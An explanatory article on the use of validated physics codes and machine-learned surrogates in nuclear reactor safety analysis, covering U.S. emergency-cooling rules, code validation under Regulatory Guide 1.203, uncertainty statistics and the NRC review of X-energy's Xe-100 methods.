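# Validated physics codes and AI surrogates in nuclear safety decisions

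## What are a physics code, an AI surrogate and a safety-significant decision?

Nuclear safety analysis aims to show, mostly by calculation, that a reactor would keep its fuel cool and its radioactive material contained if something went wrong. Engineers can't break the main pipe of a power station to see what happens, so they study parts of the problem in test rigs and calculate the behavior of the whole plant. Their main tool is the physics code, a program that computes reactor behavior by solving physical equations, using relations fitted to data where theory is insufficient. Engineers now also build surrogates, which are fast models, usually machine-learned, trained to reproduce the outputs of a physics code or the results of experiments. Either kind of model can support a safety-significant decision, meaning one that could endanger people if the analysis behind it were wrong, such as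 accepting a design limit or granting a license.

### From a broken pipe to one temperature

Most power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, and the cladding gets hotter until emergency systems bring enough water back. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle.

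The regulator wants to know whether the emergency cooling would cope with the worst such break. In the United States, the cooling system has to meet section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The rule covers every break up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water pouring from both ends. Its best-known criterion limits the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the tubes reach during the accident, to 2200 °F (1204 °C). Other criteria cap oxidation at 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, limit the hydrogen produced, and require that the core keep a shape that water can cool. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026),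 the temperature and oxidation limits began as stand-ins for that last requirement.

To get the number, an analyst simulates breaks of many sizes and in many places and looks for the most severe. The rule uses the term "evaluation model" for everything someone would need to repeat the calculation, including the codes, the assumptions, the parameter values and the procedure for handling inputs and outputs. It permits two kinds. One includes conservative features that the regulations prescribe. The other is meant to be realistic, and the analyst must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the accident stays within the limits. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes that phrase to mean 95 percent, and repeats this interpretation in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed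 in July 2026.

Suppose the limiting break comes out at 2110 °F with that allowance included, so the design passes with 90 °F to spare. Suppose someone then finds a mistake in the model. Under section 50.46, an error is significant if it moves the peak by more than 50 °F (28 °C), and the plant's owner then has 30 days to report it. This threshold is a useful scale for judging surrogates because an error of about that size is legally significant but would be hard to see on a graph of the accident. Cladding runs at very roughly 600 °F in normal operation, so 50 °F is about 3 percent of the span between that temperature and the limit.

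The NRC proposal would let a plant choose to treat the largest breaks differently, meaning those the agency expects less than about once in 100,000 reactor-years. The owner would still have to analyze them, but under nominal conditions and with no allowance for uncertainty. For plants that chose this option, the 2200 °F figure would move from the regulation into guidance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, still listed the rule as a proposal in September, and the NRC's chairman told the trade magazine POWER that the Commission would probably review a final version around the turn of the year.

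### What is inside a physics code

A code for this accident divides the plant into small volumes and moves forward in short steps of time. In each volume it keeps accounts of mass, momentum and energy, often separately for liquid and steam. For the steam in a volume V the mass account reads

V × d(αρ)/dt = inflow − outflow + Γ

where α is the share of the volume that steam fills, ρ is the steam's density and Γ is the rate at which liquid boils into it. The equation is exact bookkeeping, but nothing in it fixes Γ. The momentum account has the same trouble with friction against the pipe wall and with the drag of steam on liquid. Codes fill these holes with closure relations, which are formulas fitted to experiments that supply the quantities the conservation equations leave open.

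The effect of a closure relation is easiest to see at the cladding surface. The heat leaving each square meter equals h × (T_clad − T_coolant), where h, the heat transfer coefficient, comes from a closure relation. Suppose a rod surrounded by steam gives off 18 kilowatts per square meter after shutdown. If h is 50 watts per square meter per degree, the cladding is 360 °C hotter than the steam in a steady state. If h is 40, the difference is 450 °C. These numbers are illustrative, and in a real accident the temperature never settles like this. Lowering one fitted coefficient by 20 percent therefore raises the calculated cladding temperature by 90 °C (162 °F), more than three times the threshold for a significant error.

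The most closely studied quantity of this sort is the critical heat flux, the heat flow per unit of surface area at which boiling stops cooling the fuel effectively and the fuel's temperature can jump. Above this flux, a layer of steam keeps liquid from wetting the metal, and h falls sharply. No theory gives the critical heat flux for every pressure, flow and geometry, so codes take it from tables and fitted formulas.

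Neutrons require a separate calculation because they determine how much heat each part of the core was producing when the pipe broke. That calculation also depends on others. *Machine learning-assisted surrogate construction for full-core fuel performance analysis* (2021) describes a loop in which the neutron calculation supplies the power distribution, the coolant calculation returns water temperature and density, which alter the neutron behavior, and a fuel calculation feeds temperatures back to both. Analysts often simplify one of the three to keep the total computation manageable.

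### How engineers train a surrogate

Surrogates are usually built because the physics code takes too long to run. *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments* (2017) analyzes this same accident, a complete pipe rupture in a pressurized-water reactor, with the French code CATHARE. The study treated 27 inputs as uncertain, including initial conditions, critical flow rates and the coefficients for friction between steam and liquid. Each input had a minimum and a maximum, and the only output kept was the peak cladding temperature. CATHARE was too slow to produce all the statistics that a safety study needs, so the analysts fitted a fast statistical model to a limited number of runs, trying learning samples of 200, 400, 600 and 800. Covering every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 2²⁷ runs, about 134 million, so the fast model's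 predictions for nearly all of the input space are interpolated.

Most surrogates come about in the same way. Engineers choose the inputs and their ranges, spread sample points over them, run the code at each point, adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match, and check it on runs they had held back. The output can be much richer than one temperature. In NVIDIA's *Accelerate Clean, Modular, Nuclear Reactor Design with AI Physics*, the chip maker trains a network on simulations of a single fuel rod and the water around it. A model of the full core needs one average absorption figure for each such cell, weighted by where the neutrons are:

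Σ_avg = ∫ Σφ dV / ∫ φ dV

Here Σ measures how strongly the material absorbs neutrons at each point, and φ, the flux, measures how many neutrons pass there. Calculating φ normally requires a simulation that takes a lot of computing time. The network receives a map of the fuel, cladding and water, along with the fuel's enrichment, and produces maps of φ and Σ. The formula then uses these maps to calculate the average. The result reached an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.80 for a simpler model that predicted the average directly from a few dimensions of the rod. Both scores measure agreement with other simulations, not with measurements from a reactor.

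That last point holds for every surrogate of a code, and it is worth writing out:

T_surrogate − T_real = (T_surrogate − T_code) + (T_code − T_real)

The surrogate inherits the code's errors and adds its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) attributes the added error to noise and gaps in the training data, use outside the range of that data, a badly chosen model structure and the randomness of training. Running the full code instead avoids this added error. The surrogate's error can cancel the code's, but nobody should rely on that.

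Engineers can also train a surrogate directly on measurements instead of code output, which is common for critical heat flux. Its total error then no longer includes the code's error. It still has the same weaknesses, but relative to the experiments rather than the code. Experiments exist only for conditions where someone funded tests.

### Four jobs for AI

"Using AI in safety analysis" can mean at least four things.

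Replacing a code is the most ambitious use of a surrogate. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built a network to replace MAAP, a code for severe accidents, in which fuel melts. They trained it on 11,000 MAAP runs of one accident in a Korean reactor design, a total loss of the water that cools the plant's own equipment. The network forecasts the state of the plant every five minutes over 72 hours. The aim is to allow studies that need far more runs than MAAP can deliver.

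A network can also replace a closure relation inside a code, while the code still solves the conservation equations. Wu and colleagues cite several attempts to do this for turbulence. The code may call the network in every volume at every time step, so the network's errors affect all the later calculations.

Another use of AI is to choose or prepare runs of the physics code. A core holds tens of thousands of fuel rods, and analysts who cannot simulate them all often simulate the one they expect to perform worst. *Machine learning-assisted surrogate construction for full-core fuel performance analysis* notes that this rod does not necessarily show the most hazardous behavior. A fast surrogate could rank all the rods, and analysts could then run the physics code on the worst few. Preparing runs also includes building the code's input files.

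Finally, a language model can draft documents, such as descriptions of methods, summaries of results or replies to a regulator's questions. In this role it computes nothing, but it can misstate a number that the code calculated correctly.

AI produces the final temperature in only one of these jobs. However, the legal definition of an evaluation model includes the mathematical models, the parameter values and the procedure for treating inputs, so a learned closure relation is part of the evaluation model even when a conventional code calculates the temperature.

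### Two meanings of "deterministic"

People often say that safety decisions should rest on "deterministic" codes. The word has two meanings, and the argument goes wrong if they mix.

To a nuclear regulator, deterministic analysis means showing that the plant survives each specified accident under set assumptions, for example that outside power is lost and one safety component also fails. The alternative, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. The NRC uses "deterministic" in this regulatory sense when it writes that risk assessment would not "replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis". The word describes how analysts choose and frame the accidents, and any sort of model could do the calculations.

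In programming, a deterministic program gives the same output every time for the same input. A trained neural network is usually deterministic because its parameters are fixed, although the last digits of its output can vary on some hardware. Wu and colleagues contrast such networks with Bayesian neural networks, whose parameters follow probability distributions. Language models that choose their words by sampling are another exception. Training itself uses random starting values and random batches of data, so two training runs can produce different networks.

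Some of the most trusted physics codes use random numbers. Monte Carlo codes follow many simulated neutrons and decide each collision by a random draw. Their statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of neutrons, so halving it takes four times as many. Even these codes repeat exactly if the random number generator starts from the same seed. Realistic loss-of-coolant studies often draw their uncertain inputs at random as well. A rule that allowed only deterministic programs would therefore exclude established tools while allowing most surrogates.

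A better candidate for the dividing line is whether the model's content comes from physical law or from data, though closure relations blur it because they are fitted to data and used inside physics codes. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a subcommittee working on credibility standards for machine-learned models, and ASME's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, a conference session description, lists as an open problem why machine learning should raise special difficulties when engineers have used data-driven models for over a century. The difference seems to be one of degree. A closure relation is usually a short formula with a few fitted constants, inside equations that conserve mass and energy whatever the values of those constants. A surrogate may have millions of constants and nothing outside it that enforces conservation.

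### The main positions

In the traditional view, any number that a license depends on must come from a validated physics code, meaning one with a record of tests against experiments. AI may support this work by screening cases, preparing inputs and drafting text under human supervision.

Others want one standard of credibility for every model, stricter where an error would do more harm. The NRC proposal comes close to this, because a plant's owner could get approval for a program of testing and uncertainty estimation and then change the methods it covers without a new review each time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, supported the proposed rule in broad terms in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee also asked the NRC to state explicitly that "modeling and simulation"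 covers everything from traditional accident models to digital twins, which are running computer replicas of a plant.

A third camp mainly wants faster adoption. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says slow simulation holds back cleaner and safer designs. The NRC makes a related complaint about its own rules, though it concerns modeling methods in general. It says owners may keep an old method if switching to a better one requires a license amendment.

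The strongest skeptics doubt that even the supporting uses are safe. If a surrogate leaves the worst break off the list of runs, the reported peak will be too low even if the physics code calculates all the others correctly.

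## How does a physics code come to be accepted as evidence for a license?

In the United States, regulators approve a code only for particular uses. The NRC staff reviewed GOTHIC, a program for flow and heat transfer, to model the containment of the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor. They reviewed it separately for a helium-cooled reactor. In the NRC's *Fundamental Theory of Scientific Computer Simulation Review* (2013), Joshua Kaizer of the agency's reactor office writes that reviewers often develop requirements for one simulation and one use, and need new ones if either changes.

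The present process dates from 1988, when the NRC changed its emergency cooling rule to allow realistic calculations and then needed a way to judge how wrong they might be. In 1989 it published the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty method (CSAU), using a large pipe break as the worked example. CSAU has 14 steps and starts from a finished code. The analyst specifies the accident and the plant, ranks the phenomena, checks whether the code can represent the important ones, compares it with tests at several scales and combines the uncertainties. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan notes in a draft standard that the method was developed in research on loss-of-coolant accidents and later applied to other kinds of analysis.

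The NRC (2006) issued Regulatory Guide 1.203 together with matching instructions for its own reviewers. The guide applies the same thinking to models that developers have yet to build, in 20 steps divided into four groups. During drafting, industry commenters objected to going through the whole process for small changes to approved methods, and the NRC staff added a graded version.

In the publicly available *Regulatory Audit Report Xe-100 Topical Reports*, NRC staff match the documents of a recent applicant, X-energy, to the guide one step at a time. X-energy is developing the Xe-100, a reactor with a thermal output of 200 megawatts. Its fuel is in graphite balls, called pebbles, which move slowly down through the core while helium carries off the heat. The chemical manufacturer Dow wants to build a station of four Xe-100 reactors, called Long Mott, at its Seadrift site in Texas.

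### Deciding what the model has to get right

In steps 1 to 4, the developer states which accidents and which plant the model is for, and picks the outputs that will decide whether the plant passes, which the guide calls figures of merit. The developer then lists the components and processes to include and ranks the phenomena by their effect on those outputs. For a water-cooled reactor, the best-known figure of merit is the peak cladding temperature. The Xe-100 has no cladding tubes, and its accident calculation ends with a radiation dose outside the plant, which must not exceed 25 rem in any two hours at the edge of the exclusion area. Fuel temperature affects this dose because hotter fuel lets more radioactive material diffuse out.

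A panel of experts usually ranks the phenomena, and the ranking determines how much effort each one gets. The NRC's instructions to reviewers are in its *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*. A 2013 draft for a small reactor called mPower calls for a relatively accurate model and a detailed assessment for a phenomenon that ranks high, but allows a cruder model for one that ranks low. This is a sensible way to spend limited money, but it makes mistakes at this stage hard to catch, because nobody designs a test or estimates an uncertainty for a phenomenon that the panel left off the list.

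The Xe-100 ranking was coarse in places. X-energy ranked phenomena for groups of parts, such as the metal structures on the primary side, so the reactor vessel and the core barrel received the same importance. The NRC staff asked whether the company had capped the number of phenomena, which could have excluded an important one. X-energy said it had not set a cap.

### Small rigs and a large plant

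In steps 5 to 9, the developer assembles the experiments for validation, which means using measurements to check how well a model represents the real system for a stated use. A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as the flow of heat from a hot rod into steam, so the developer can judge a single closure relation and bound its error. Integral tests, which reproduce a whole cooling system at reduced size, are also needed because relations that work individually can still give poor results together. NRC reviewers expect comparisons with both kinds of test over the entire range of conditions in the accident. Records from real plants usually count only as supporting evidence, since plant instruments rarely give enough detail to test individual models.

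No rig is as big as a plant, so the developer has to argue that the small system behaves like the large one in the ways that matter. If a rig's pipes are as tall as the reactor's but only a tenth as wide, the rig holds a hundredth of the water but has a tenth of the wall area, so each liter of water touches ten times as much hot metal. When the pressure falls, the metal can boil off a larger share of the water in the rig than in the plant. Engineers call this a distortion. They can't remove every distortion, so in a scaling analysis they choose which ratios to preserve and estimate the effect of the distortions that remain.

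X-energy, for example, needs to know how fast pebbles travel down the middle of its reactor core compared with the edge, because this determines how long each pebble is exposed to neutrons. It plans to check its calculation against an existing experiment, ANABEK. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for X Energy LLC's Topical Report* (2025), the experiment and the reactor have similar values for four quantities: core height relative to core diameter, core diameter relative to pebble diameter, the width of the exit chute relative to a pebble, and the angle of the funnel at the bottom. X-energy will compare relative times instead of seconds, and its preliminary goal is agreement within 10 percent.

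X-energy told the staff that it currently has no plans to build new scaled facilities and will apply its scaling method to older data. This saves considerable time and money, but the company must show that tests designed for other purposes resemble its reactor closely enough.

### Writing the model and checking the arithmetic

Steps 10 to 12 cover the development plan, the structure of the model and its closure relations. Most of the closure relations in X-energy's model are standard options in GOTHIC or in Flownex, a program that models flow through networks of pipes and equipment. A few are specific to the Xe-100, and X-energy was still developing or validating them at the time of the audit.

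Developers also have to verify the program, which means checking whether it solves its chosen equations correctly. They can do this without an experiment, by running a problem that has an exact solution and repeatedly halving the width of the cells. If the numerical method is second-order accurate, the error should fall by about a factor of four each time, for example from 8 °C to 2 °C to 0.5 °C. If it falls more slowly, there is probably a programming mistake, or the method doesn't suit the problem. A program can pass this test and still be wrong about the reactor, because its equations may be wrong or incomplete.

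The NRC instructions require assessments to use the frozen version of the code that the developer submitted, unless the developer can justify an exception, because even small changes can alter results that nobody expected them to affect. The comparisons with experiments must also use the same code options as the plant calculation, because otherwise a developer could tune the options to each test.

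### The decision on adequacy

In the last eight steps, the developer assesses the model. The assessment starts with the model's parts, checking the origin of each closure relation and its performance in separate-effects tests. It then covers the whole model, including the conservation equations, the component models and the results of integral tests. Step 20 is to determine the biases and uncertainties of the complete model. If the model isn't adequate, the developer goes back to an earlier step.

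The NRC instructions require comparing a code's results with all the important measured variables, because a code can match one of them through errors that cancel. For example, a code might overestimate both the heat that the fuel produces and the steam flow that carries heat away. The calculated cladding temperature could then match the test but be badly wrong in the plant, where the two errors may not cancel.

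X-energy's plan for its core codes illustrates how developers express accuracy in numbers. With m for the measured value and p for the predicted value at each of N time steps, the bias is

bias = (1/N) × Σ(m − p)

and the company will also report the standard deviation of the same differences. It needs both. A code that runs 30 °C too hot for the first half of a test and 30 °C too cold for the second half has a bias of zero and a standard deviation of about 30 °C. Neither figure singles out the peak, which is the value that a limit usually applies to.

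When an applicant uses the code for licensing, the combined uncertainty of the code and of its application to the plant must be smaller than the margin to the limit. A rough model can therefore be good enough for a plant with a large margin.

### Prescribed pessimism or a realistic estimate

Appendix K of 10 CFR Part 50 sets out the older way to allow for error in emergency cooling calculations. The analyst normally assumes that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, and that radioactive decay then produces 1.2 times the heat given by a proposed standard from 1971. Other provisions prescribe the formula for the reaction between zirconium and steam and rule out some favorable kinds of heat transfer. The analyst doesn't have to determine the code's uncertainty, because the pessimistic assumptions are supposed to cover it.

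The fuel rod in the earlier example runs 360 °C hotter than the steam around it. Raising the decay heat by 20 percent increases that difference to 432 °C, while lowering the heat transfer coefficient by 20 percent increases it to 450 °C. The decay heat rule alone would therefore cover most of a serious error in a closure relation, even if nobody had noticed the error. That seems to be the best argument for Appendix K. The main argument against it is that it hides the real margin. Combining several pessimistic assumptions can also produce a simulated accident that would never happen in that form.

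A best-estimate analysis replaces the prescribed pessimism with an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Owners may still use Appendix K instead, according to the NRC guidance on such calculations, but they have commercial reasons to switch. *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* (Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011), written for the reactor vendor Westinghouse, says that owners wanted more margin so they could raise their plants' power and operate them more flexibly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Westinghouse and others have used best-estimate methods for large breaks since the mid-1990s, and Westinghouse later developed a method for breaks of every size. Where owners used the extra margin to raise power, some of the earlier allowance for unknown errors is gone.

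An applicant can use both approaches. X-energy told the NRC staff that it expects large margins in the short-term calculations, which it runs with Flownex, so pessimistic inputs should be enough. Some of the long-term calculations in GOTHIC come closer to the fuel temperature limits, and X-energy plans to use a best estimate with an uncertainty analysis for those.

### What 59 runs establish

In a common form of uncertainty analysis, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution, draws a random value for each one, runs the code, and repeats. The usual goal is a 95/95 bound, a value high enough that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of possible outcomes fall at or below it. The number of runs needed comes from a result the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

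Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but each random run has a 0.95 chance of landing below it. The chance that n independent runs all land below it is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case at least one run reaches T₉₅ or higher, and then so does the largest run. The largest run is therefore a valid bound with confidence

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 58 runs this is 0.949, just short of the target. For 59 runs it is 0.952.

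The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the distribution of results. The French study with 27 uncertain inputs would need 59 runs of CATHARE for this bound, and so would a study with three. This weakens one common reason for building a surrogate, since an organization that can run the physics code 59 times can get the bound directly from it. The organization may still need thousands of runs to find the worst break or to learn which inputs matter most.

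The largest of 59 runs is a crude estimate, though, because it lies on average at about the 98th percentile and changes with each new sample. With 93 runs the analyst can use the second largest value, which tends to vary less. Simultaneous bounds on three outputs, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, require 124 runs under the standard extension of the method. The confidence figure assumes that the analyst planned one sample and reported it. An analyst who drew three samples of 59 and reported the lowest maximum would have about a 14 percent chance of giving a value that is too low, instead of about 5 percent.

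The 95 percent figures cover only the sampling of the inputs the analyst listed, over the ranges the analyst chose. If those inputs include the coefficients of closure relations, with ranges taken from separate-effects tests, the bound also accounts for that part of the code's error. It cannot account for physics missing from the code. Suppose the largest of 59 runs is 2110 °F and the code omits a process that would add 100 °F in the real plant. Every run is then 100 °F too low, and although the statistics are correct, the bound should have been 2210 °F, which is over the limit. More runs wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone would have to think of the missing process or run an experiment in which it occurs.

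### Software control, conditions and a second calculation

A sound method can still produce a wrong number if someone uses the wrong version of a file. The NRC therefore requires developers to maintain a code under a quality assurance program that meets Appendix B of Part 50, the same rules that apply to a plant's safety equipment. The program covers version and document control, testing, user training, and procedures for correcting errors, which do occur in approved codes. A qualified engineer must be able to follow the documentation without asking its author. The theory manual must give the origin of the closure relations and the limits within which each model in the code applies.

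Some codes come from outside the nuclear industry. STAR-CCM+, which X-energy uses for its pebbles, is a widely used commercial package for fluid flow. Regulatory Guide 1.231 describes how a company can show that commercial software is fit for safety-related work.

Incomplete documents can keep a review from starting. The NRC staff found that an early version of X-energy's GOTHIC and Flownex report lacked enough detail for a review to begin, and noted that at least two of its references were fundamental to the company's request. X-energy withdrew that version, according to the NRC's *Xe-100* page, and submitted a revised *Xe-100 Licensing Topical Report GOTHIC and Flownex Analysis Codes Qualification* (2024). The staff's audit led to a further revision in March 2025.

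When the staff approve a method, they attach limitations and conditions, which may restrict it to certain designs, conditions or stages of licensing. A later applicant can cite the approved report instead of defending the method from the beginning, but must stay within those limits or justify going beyond them.

The NRC can also run its own calculations of an accident. In a research plan from the mid-1990s, it committed to keeping the ability to run, modify and assess its own plant codes, including RELAP5 and versions of TRAC. For severe accidents it has MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops. Homeland Security News Wire's *Extending Nuclear Power Accident Code for Advanced Reactor Designs* describes Sandia's work to extend MELCOR to new fuels, coolants and reactor shapes so that the agency can evaluate them. A confirmatory calculation that uses a different code and input prepared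 by different people can expose a mistake or an optimistic assumption in the applicant's model. It offers less protection against gaps in knowledge that both codes share, because codes that took their closure relations from the same experiments may agree on a wrong result.

### Long Mott

X-energy's safety calculation passes through several codes. VSOP (Very Superior Old Programs) calculates neutron behavior, the power distribution and the decay heat, using pebble movements from STAR-CCM+. A more detailed neutron code, MCNP, calculates the strength of the control rods, because strong absorbers are difficult to model with VSOP's simpler equations. Brian Froese of X-energy described the remaining steps at a June 2025 meeting of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards X-Energy Design Center Subcommittee* (2025). The company's risk analysts define the accidents, other analysts simulate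 them in Flownex and GOTHIC, and an in-house code called XSTERM calculates a dose from the results. X-energy had completed about three iterations from design to dose, and Froese agreed that a total of five to seven was more typical.

The Long Mott application refers to X-energy's reports on these methods. The main codes were at different stages when the NRC staff reviewed the reports in 2024 and 2025.

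| Code | What it calculates | State of validation in the 2024–2025 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| VSOP | Neutrons, power, decay heat | Incomplete; plan to use three sets of experiments and comparisons with more detailed codes |
| STAR-CCM+ | Pebble movement | Incomplete; plan to compare with ANABEK |
| Flownex | Short-term flows, pressures and temperatures | Many comparisons with experiments already available; some Xe-100 closure relations unfinished |
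| GOTHIC | Long-term fuel temperatures | Some Xe-100 closure relations unfinished; uncertainty analysis planned |
| XSTERM | Release of radioactive material and dose | Validation planned; method limited to preliminary analysis |

Flownex had the most validation evidence, mostly from comparisons M-Tech Industrial had done while developing and maintaining the code. In the SANA experiment, which raised heating power from 10 to 25 kilowatts, Flownex overpredicted the initial temperature rise and slightly overpredicted the final temperature. In blowdown tests, it slightly overpredicted pressure when the system was losing pressure and slightly underpredicted it when the system was gaining pressure. It followed the data from a small model of a pebble-bed plant very closely. These results are encouraging, but "slightly" and "very closely" are the staff's words in an audit summary, and a licensing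 margin must be based on numbers. Overestimating temperature also errs on the safe side for a fuel limit, but underestimating rising pressure does not for a pressure limit.

The committee also questioned the physical claims. Froese said the reactor could shut itself down without control rods. Committee member Scott Palmtag asked whether the power would fall to zero or settle at a lower level. After some discussion, X-energy's staff explained that in the accidents being considered, the chain reaction would stop while the core was hot and could restart at low power once the core cooled, after roughly 100 to 130 hours.

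The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) found reasonable assurance, based on the preliminary design, that the final design will conform to its design basis with adequate margin for safety. Under NRC rules, an applicant for a construction permit doesn't have to show its safety margins with approved evaluation models or have enough test data to assess the codes. It must describe the research that will settle any open safety questions before construction ends.

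X-energy therefore still has a lot to do. Its main report on accident methods did not address steps 13 to 20 of the guide, which make up the whole assessment of adequacy. In August 2025 the staff approved the core design methods, but only for preliminary analysis. X-energy had said that VSOP and STAR-CCM+ could not support a final safety analysis until it finished verifying and validating them and the NRC approved the results. For the final design, the staff expect details of how much helium bypasses the fuel and validation of the German decay heat standard for this reactor. They also want an analysis of xenon-induced power oscillations, evidence that the chosen experiments resemble the Xe-100, and biases and uncertainties for the values that the core codes pass to the accident analysis.

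The NRC granted a construction permit for a nuclear plant based partly on codes whose validation was unfinished when its staff reviewed the methods. At this stage, the agency does not require every code that supports its decision to be validated. That position is defensible because a reactor without fuel poses no nuclear hazard. The plant needs a separate operating license before anyone can load fuel, and Dow expects startup in the early 2030s (Chemical Processing, *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*). Until then, most of the risk is financial, since poor test results could force changes to a plant already under construction. A regulator may also find it harder to refuse a license once a plant is built.

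## What do nuclear regulators now allow AI to do in safety analysis?

No NRC regulation explicitly forbids AI surrogates in safety analysis or specifies what evidence would make one acceptable. An applicant who proposed one today would face rules and guidance written with physics codes in mind, including the 20 steps of Regulatory Guide 1.203. British law prescribes fewer methods, but regulators there have so far tried out AI on inspection and waste handling, not accident calculations.

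Most of what regulators have published about AI is not legally binding. It consists of research reports, workshop talks and statements of principle, which give some idea of what reviewers will ask. NRC regulations bind everyone who holds or seeks a license, and each license binds the plant it covers. Regulatory guides describe approaches that the NRC staff accept, but applicants may use a different approach if they can show that it meets the regulation.

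### The gap review

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its regulations and guidance were adequate for AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and reported in October 2024. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas.

The institute asked whether each guide's scope could include AI, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave reviewers an adequate basis for evaluating it. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Several categories concern work that the guides assume a person will do, such as periodic testing. Surrogates come under "special computations". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute thought that AI could support such computations, particularly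 where there are databases to learn from, but that the guidance was generally insufficient for evaluating them.

So the framework can be "generally sufficient" to permit an AI calculation but give a reviewer little basis for judging it. The institute described the standard check, which compares the model's error on held-back data with its error on the training data. It wanted AI practitioners to recommend further systematic checks. These are needed because held-back data usually cover the same conditions as the training data, so they reveal little about how well the model extrapolates beyond them. The institute also said designs should actively identify anomalous-looking outputs and inputs very different from the training data.

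The review found that the regulations generally don't prescribe a method of computation, but call for physics-based models for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness.

### Does the law really require physics?

For emergency cooling, what regulators allow AI to do depends on which of the two permitted kinds of analysis the owner chooses. Section 50.46 in the eCFR requires owners to calculate cooling performance with "an acceptable evaluation model". An owner who chooses a realistic analysis must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show that the technique realistically describes how the reactor system behaves. These requirements do not mention "physics-based" models or conservation equations, so a lawyer could argue that a well-tested neural network qualifies.

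An engineer would find that argument hard to support. Nobody has measured a complete pipe rupture in a full-size plant, so a network trained on experiments would have to extrapolate from small test rigs without equations relating the two scales. A network trained on simulations from a physics code would avoid this problem only by relying on the code, which would still need validation.

Appendix K, which governs the older, more pessimistic analysis, is much more specific. It lists seven effects that the momentum equation must account for, including wall friction and gravity, and requires studies showing that the solution converges as the analyst changes the size of the volumes and the time steps. A network that calculates peak cladding temperature directly from 27 inputs has no momentum equation and no time steps. The institute's description therefore fits Appendix K well but is too strong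 for the realistic option.

Section 50.46 also applies only to water-cooled reactors with uranium oxide fuel in zirconium-alloy cladding, so it doesn't cover the Xe-100, which uses helium coolant and graphite pebbles. For such a reactor, the main obstacle to using a surrogate is the general requirement to show that the analysis is adequate.

The fracture rules concern the steel vessel around the core. Neutrons gradually make the steel brittle, and if emergency cooling then sends cold water into a hot vessel under pressure, a small flaw could grow into a crack. Section 50.61 requires owners of pressurized-water reactors to calculate a reference temperature that rises as the steel becomes more brittle. The increase is

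ΔT = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

where f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter, log is the base-10 logarithm, and CF is a factor that depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. If CF is 100 °F, the increase is 100 °F at a dose of 1 and about 129 °F at a dose of 3. After adding the starting value and a margin, the owner compares the total with a screening limit, which is 270 °F for plates and 300 °F for welds that run around the vessel.

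The constants in this formula come from fits to tests on irradiated steel, so "physics-based" is an odd description of it. It has more in common with a closure relation than with a conservation law. The newer alternative in section 50.61a is closer to physics because it has separate terms for two kinds of damage in the metal, but its constants are fitted too. The regulations exclude neural networks by specifying the formulas. Owners can adjust the result using steel samples from their own vessels, but they can't substitute a different model, even one that predicts the measurements better, without an exemption or a rule change.

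### Changing the method at an operating plant

Most American reactors already have a license and a safety analysis report that describes how the owner did the calculations. Section 50.59 determines when the owner can make changes without asking the NRC first. It lists eight conditions that require a license amendment, and the eighth is a departure from a method of evaluation described in the report.

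The regulation treats changing part of a method differently from switching to another method. The owner may change an element of the existing method without NRC approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Suppose the report gives a peak containment pressure of 45 psi against a limit of 50, and the owner replaces one closure relation with a learned one. If the new answer is 47 psi, the change is conservative under the industry's guidance because the result has moved toward the limit. If it is 41 psi, the change has created margin, and the owner needs NRC approval unless a 4 psi difference falls within the normal error of such analyses. The rule therefore makes surrogates that add margin harder to adopt than those that don't.

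Replacing the whole code with a surrogate means changing to another method, which the owner can do without a license amendment only if the NRC has approved the new method for the intended application. A surrogate trained on an approved code probably does not count as a faster version of the same method, because its results can differ from the code's anywhere between its training points, and the NRC's approval of the code did not cover those differences.

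Using a surrogate for exploration generally doesn't trigger section 50.59, as long as the analysis in the safety report still follows the method described there. But if that method includes a procedure for finding the worst break, using a surrogate for that search changes an element of the method.

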